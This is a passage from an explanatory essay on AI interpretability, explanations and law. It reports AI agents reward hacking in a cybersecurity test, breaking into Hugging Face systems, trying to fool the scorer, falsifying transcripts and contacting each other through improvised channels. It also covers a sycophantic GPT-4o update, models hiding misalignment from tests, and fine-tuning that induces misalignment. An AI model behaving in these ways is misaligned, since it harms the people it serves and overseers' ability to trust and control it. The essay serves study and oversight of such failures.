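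Vetter and colleagues then predicted that, if a feature represents a villain from the model's pre-training text, training on text about villains should make the model behave like one. To test this, they searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many about villains, domination and abuse. They added a suitable user prompt to each document, cleaned up the text, and fine-tuned models on the result. In another version, they fine-tuned models on new questions and answers that a language model wrote using the documents only as inspiration. The table shows the highest rate that each kind of material produced in Gemma 3 27B at the same learning rate.

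| Training material | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| harmful medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| human-written documents that activated the feature | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| model-written answers based on those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| model-written answers based on random documents | 4.0% | similar to the row above |

The simplest version of the prediction failed, because the human-written documents mostly made the model incoherent. The subject matter had some effect, since answers based on the villain documents caused more misalignment than answers based on random ones. But the form of the text also mattered, and the experiment can't show whether the important part was the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text. Anyone who had used the explanation to decide which documents were dangerous would have raised many false alarms.

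Another prediction, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), did better. The researchers extracted a set of persona directions from a model before making any misaligned version of it. They then intervened on these directions, using random directions as a control, and concluded that the persona directions help cause the later misalignment. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's original result because the researchers fixed the directions in advance.

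A single villain persona looks like too simple an explanation, though. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others still identified as aligned AI systems. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to persona explanations altogether because they treat models too much like people. It recommends studying how similar the model's representations of the training examples are to its representations of other prompts.

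The persona explanation has therefore predicted some things about new models, mainly that they would contain similar features and that changing those features would change their behaviour. It has been less successful at predicting which data would cause the problem, and that is what a developer would most like to know before training.

### The flattering GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment came from data that researchers had deliberately made harmful, but an ordinary update to GPT-4o also had a harmful side effect. The updated model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

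OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's mistakes with an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

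Four kinds of check could have caught the problem:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them identified sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it. Testers were uneasy about an update to the model, but OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good. The user trial was a particularly poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the model's answers, and the update had rewarded the model for answers that users liked. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the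 trial.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the evidence is hard to quantify, and to offer some new versions to volunteers first. It also admitted that its evaluations "won't catch everything". The new tests should help detect sycophancy in future models, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal a different side effect. In this case, a fairly simple behavioural test would probably have been enough, and writing one didn't require understanding the model's neurons.

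### Working out motives after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The instructions for the test didn't allow this. Two reports in August investigated why the agents did this, relying largely on their chains of thought.

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. It stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts more weight on another motive, concluding that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,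 spent six days at OpenAI with records from about 1,300 agents.

These accounts overlap more than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The labelling agents marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 were interested in both. When the labelling agents had to pick a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, but Wijk and colleagues warn that the two were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

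In a smaller set of transcripts that Wijk and colleagues had checked for this, agents often wrote that they were acting outside the task, so they hadn't just misunderstood it. One agent acknowledged this and continued because the "task [was] impossible, peers doing it".

OpenAI's figures support the first half of that excuse without relying on what the agents wrote about their motives. In its own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Impossible tasks were very probably an important cause, although harder tasks also kept agents working longer, which gave them more time to go astray.

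Much else stayed uncertain. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't read them in full and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

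An even bigger problem was that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for most of the activity, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either. So nobody could rerun the test without the impossible tasks to see whether the model behaved differently. A chain of thought can also leave out real causes, as the hint tests showed, so it is probably a better guide to what the agents planned than to why they were willing to do it.

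OpenAI searched the training records for the origin of that willingness. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and so had attempts to get around the limits of the environment. Some of these attempts had earned rewards. For example, one agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program earned a reward by copying it. OpenAI also believes that models learned to contact each other through improvised channels because training had rewarded them for working together through an official one.

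This history is plausible, but confirming it would require training a similar model without those rewards. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate the training, so their work doesn't provide an independent check. In preliminary tests afterwards, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its public products reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that their absence from the original tests mattered a great deal, but it doesn't explain why the model attacked infrastructure without them.

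OpenAI also had less excuse for being surprised than these uncertainties suggest. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. An alert on 27 June had led staff to related activity in the same kind of test, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. According to OpenAI, the models were "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the scorer. Better tools for reading activations wouldn't have helped if nobody acted on what the models had written in plain English. OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought more closely.

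### Forecasts from inside the model

Tools that look inside a model would be most valuable if they gave a warning before any test of behaviour did. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data and watched the toxic persona feature:

| Share of bad data | Toxic persona feature | Test of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, health advice or code | clearly more active | 0% |
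| 25%, health advice | more active | some misalignment |
| 75%, code | more active | mild misalignment |

The feature responded to much smaller amounts of bad data than the behavioural test did. The meaning of this result depends on whether the models were already harmful at 5% bad data. If they were harmless, the feature was a correct sign that more of the same data would cause trouble, but the models were still fine to use.

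They may not have been harmless. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting bad data with good data can hide misalignment from general tests, while the model still misbehaves on prompts that resemble the bad examples. Later training on good data can hide it in the same way. This is a reason for caution about one of OpenAI's most encouraging results, in which brief training on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%. In either case, the feature might reveal misalignment that the test missed, but to find out, someone would have to check the same models with both.

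A developer could also examine the data before training. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice. A model's shift along one of these directions during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much of the trait it showed afterwards. They proposed measuring training examples along the same directions to flag suspicious datasets before training. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such directions with a calculation of how each example would change the model, and reports higher accuracy. These methods can forecast behaviour, but someone has to choose the trait first, so a developer who had never thought of sycophancy would not have looked for it.

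Wang and colleagues made a limited attempt to remove this requirement by ranking features by how much their activation changed on the training data alone, without the 44 prompts meant to elicit misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million. A person could read 100 feature descriptions and might well become suspicious. But the researchers don't know how well the next step, identifying which features matter, would work without a test for the bad behaviour. They also describe their case as relatively easy, because they already knew about the misalignment, could reproduce it readily and were comparing models before and after only brief training.

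Interpretability has mostly helped Anthropic understand behaviour it had already seen in new models, such as early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replying in the wrong language. The test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was closer to a forecast. Before release, Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the measured misalignment rate rose from 0%, which gave the company good reason to distrust the original figure. Anthropic would have to compare both rates with the model's behaviour in ordinary use to find out which was the better forecast.

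## What explanations do to human judgement, and what the law asks of them

Developers can compare a model with earlier versions, search its training data and change its activations. A doctor or a loan officer usually sees only the model's answer and an explanation, and has to decide whether to accept the answer. An explanation helps if it leads people to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones.

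Researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts an output that is wrong. They usually measure it as

overreliance = wrong outputs that people accept / all wrong outputs that people see

People overrely on AI even when it gives no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

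### Explanations that persuade

Early studies seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, and they would have done better still by following it every time.

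Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME or an expert highlighted words or phrases, and for the LSAT questions the explanation was a short written argument.

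The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people got 89% right with the confidence score alone and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. An expert's explanations were no better than LIME's on the reviews, so the poor quality of the explanations probably wasn't the main problem.

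Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to trust it less.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had a different theory of why explanations had failed. They thought people didn't bother to check explanations because checking often took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

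The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, 50-by-50 mazes. The estimated reduction was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. If that scale is log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, an overreliance rate of 50% would fall to about 15%.

Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check and did not reduce overreliance. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

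A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it works. Its usefulness here did not depend on faithfulness, since the AI was simulated and had no reasoning for the path to reflect. The path helped people check the exit, which they could do without knowing how anyone had found it.

### Longer explanations

Both experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, which explain their answers in fluent paragraphs. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

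With the models' usual explanations, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they were more confident in the right answer about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

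Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

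Admitting uncertainty worked better. People were less confident when an answer began "I am not sure". When the researchers selected cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not get more of the exam questions right themselves, because most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when warned that the model might be wrong. All three models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently, but people may still tend to trust longer explanations.

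### Adding sources

Many chatbots now cite sources, which give people something to check besides the explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared sources with explanations in an experiment with 308 people. It used 12 yes-or-no style questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an invented language model, half of them wrong, and then gave their own.

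| What participants saw | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Own accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers. Explanations made people agree more with both, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Even so, the best overall accuracy was only slightly better than tossing a coin, partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions that people tend to get wrong.

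The explanations in this experiment could not have been faithful, because Kim and colleagues produced them by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. ChatGPT wrote a persuasive case for the wrong answers too, though three of its 12 attempts contradicted themselves. In one, it wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

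The sources were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the wrong answers. Sources that a model had invented or misread might not have helped. People opened the real sources in only 22 to 28% of cases.

### Doctors and language models

Explanations might be more useful to experts, who have the knowledge that most of these participants lacked, but the evidence so far is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

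A more encouraging result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
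- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The 95% interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the benefit of the reasoning itself could be very small.

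Some of the step-by-step group's advantage may also have come from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the patients correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers statistically adjusted for this difference. But when they looked only at patients for whom GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect.

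Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed the wrong top suggestion 80% of the time. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

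*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when doctors judge an AI system's sources themselves. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them. In this study, CORA ran on Meta's Llama-4 Scout. The doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

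Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The study had no comparison group that simply got a second chance to answer, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

The most worrying result concerns the 48 cases in which the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomise whether the sources seemed supportive. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favourably.

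*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's written reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning contained errors. People who agreed with the answer also noticed fewer errors.

### A refused phone contract

The explanations discussed so far are meant to help someone decide whether to accept an output. People affected by an automated decision instead need an explanation to find out what happened and perhaps to contest the decision.

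In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's highest court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025, press release on case C-203/22).

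The company has to describe the procedure and principles it used, so that the person can understand which of their personal data were used in the decision, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains. If the company thinks the information includes a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

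This right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone, but the same court had already interpreted that category broadly in 2023. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human makes the final decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation, rather than the company that developed it.

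Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications as examples.

The date from which people can use this right is unclear. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* gives the Act's original date, 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for Annex III systems, 2 December 2027, applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on a literal reading the EU did not postpone it.

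But the rule that defines a high-risk system is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. A cautious organisation should assume that the duty already applies. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also warns companies not to assume that the amendments postponed everything.

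### Whether a false explanation could satisfy the law

In the earlier loan example, an analyst gave income as the reason for decisions that depended only on the postcode. That explanation was plausible, but it should fail under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* describes the duty as explaining the procedure and principles "actually applied", and the model never applied a rule about income. The explanation would also lead the applicant to challenge the use of income rather than the use of the postcode.

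A bank might still get away with giving a false explanation, because the applicant can't easily tell that it is false. The bank might not know either, for instance if it relied on conditional Shapley values. A lender that asked a chatbot to assess applicants and then explain its assessments would have even weaker grounds for claiming to know which principles the chatbot had applied. The duty is much easier to meet when the model is a short list of rules, which is a legal argument for Rudin's readable models.

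Article 86 seems easier to satisfy without understanding the model. A loan officer could truthfully write that the system scored the applicant 40 out of 100, that the bank refuses anyone below 50, and that the score was the main reason for the refusal. This explains the system's role and the main element of the decision, but not why the score was 40. Courts will have to decide whether that is "meaningful" enough. If they also require reasons for the score, a false reason should fail, since it is not a meaningful explanation of the decision. But Article 86 does not set out how to test whether a reason is faithful.

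### What a user can check

People who use a chatbot can test some of what it writes without access to its weights or activations. Most of these tests show whether an answer is right, and only one shows anything about what influenced the answer.

Users who check a model's sources need to find the passage that supports the claim, because a cited page can exist and be about the right subject without supporting it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors judged that only 60.6% of the sources supported CORA's answer. When most of the doctors who checked a question found at least one supportive source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. A supportive source is therefore good evidence, but about one such answer in 14 was still wrong. An important decision justifies looking for a source that the model didn't cite.

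**Calculations.** Anyone with a calculator can divide 213 million by 430 million, get just under a half, and reject the claim about Brazil. Users can check totals, dates and unit conversions in the same way. A correct calculation supports the answer even if the model reached that answer another way, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. The user should also check the input numbers, because a model can do correct arithmetic with invented figures.

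The user can ask the same question again in a new conversation, changing one detail that shouldn't matter. Someone using a chatbot to compare job applicants could change only a name. Someone who asked "I think this contract is valid, am I right?" could ask again without giving an opinion, or with the opposite one. Researchers use this kind of intervention too, and it can reveal an influence that the model's explanation leaves out.

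Models sometimes change their answers at random, so one changed answer proves little. Suppose a user asks the same question ten times with each name. If the chatbot recommends the applicant nine times under one name and twice under the other, the name very probably matters. If it recommends the applicant six times under one name and four times under the other, the difference could easily be chance.

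The test only works for details the user thinks of changing, and it requires being able to query the model again. A refused loan applicant usually can't resubmit the form to the bank's model with a different postcode, but a regulator or court with access to the model could do it for them.
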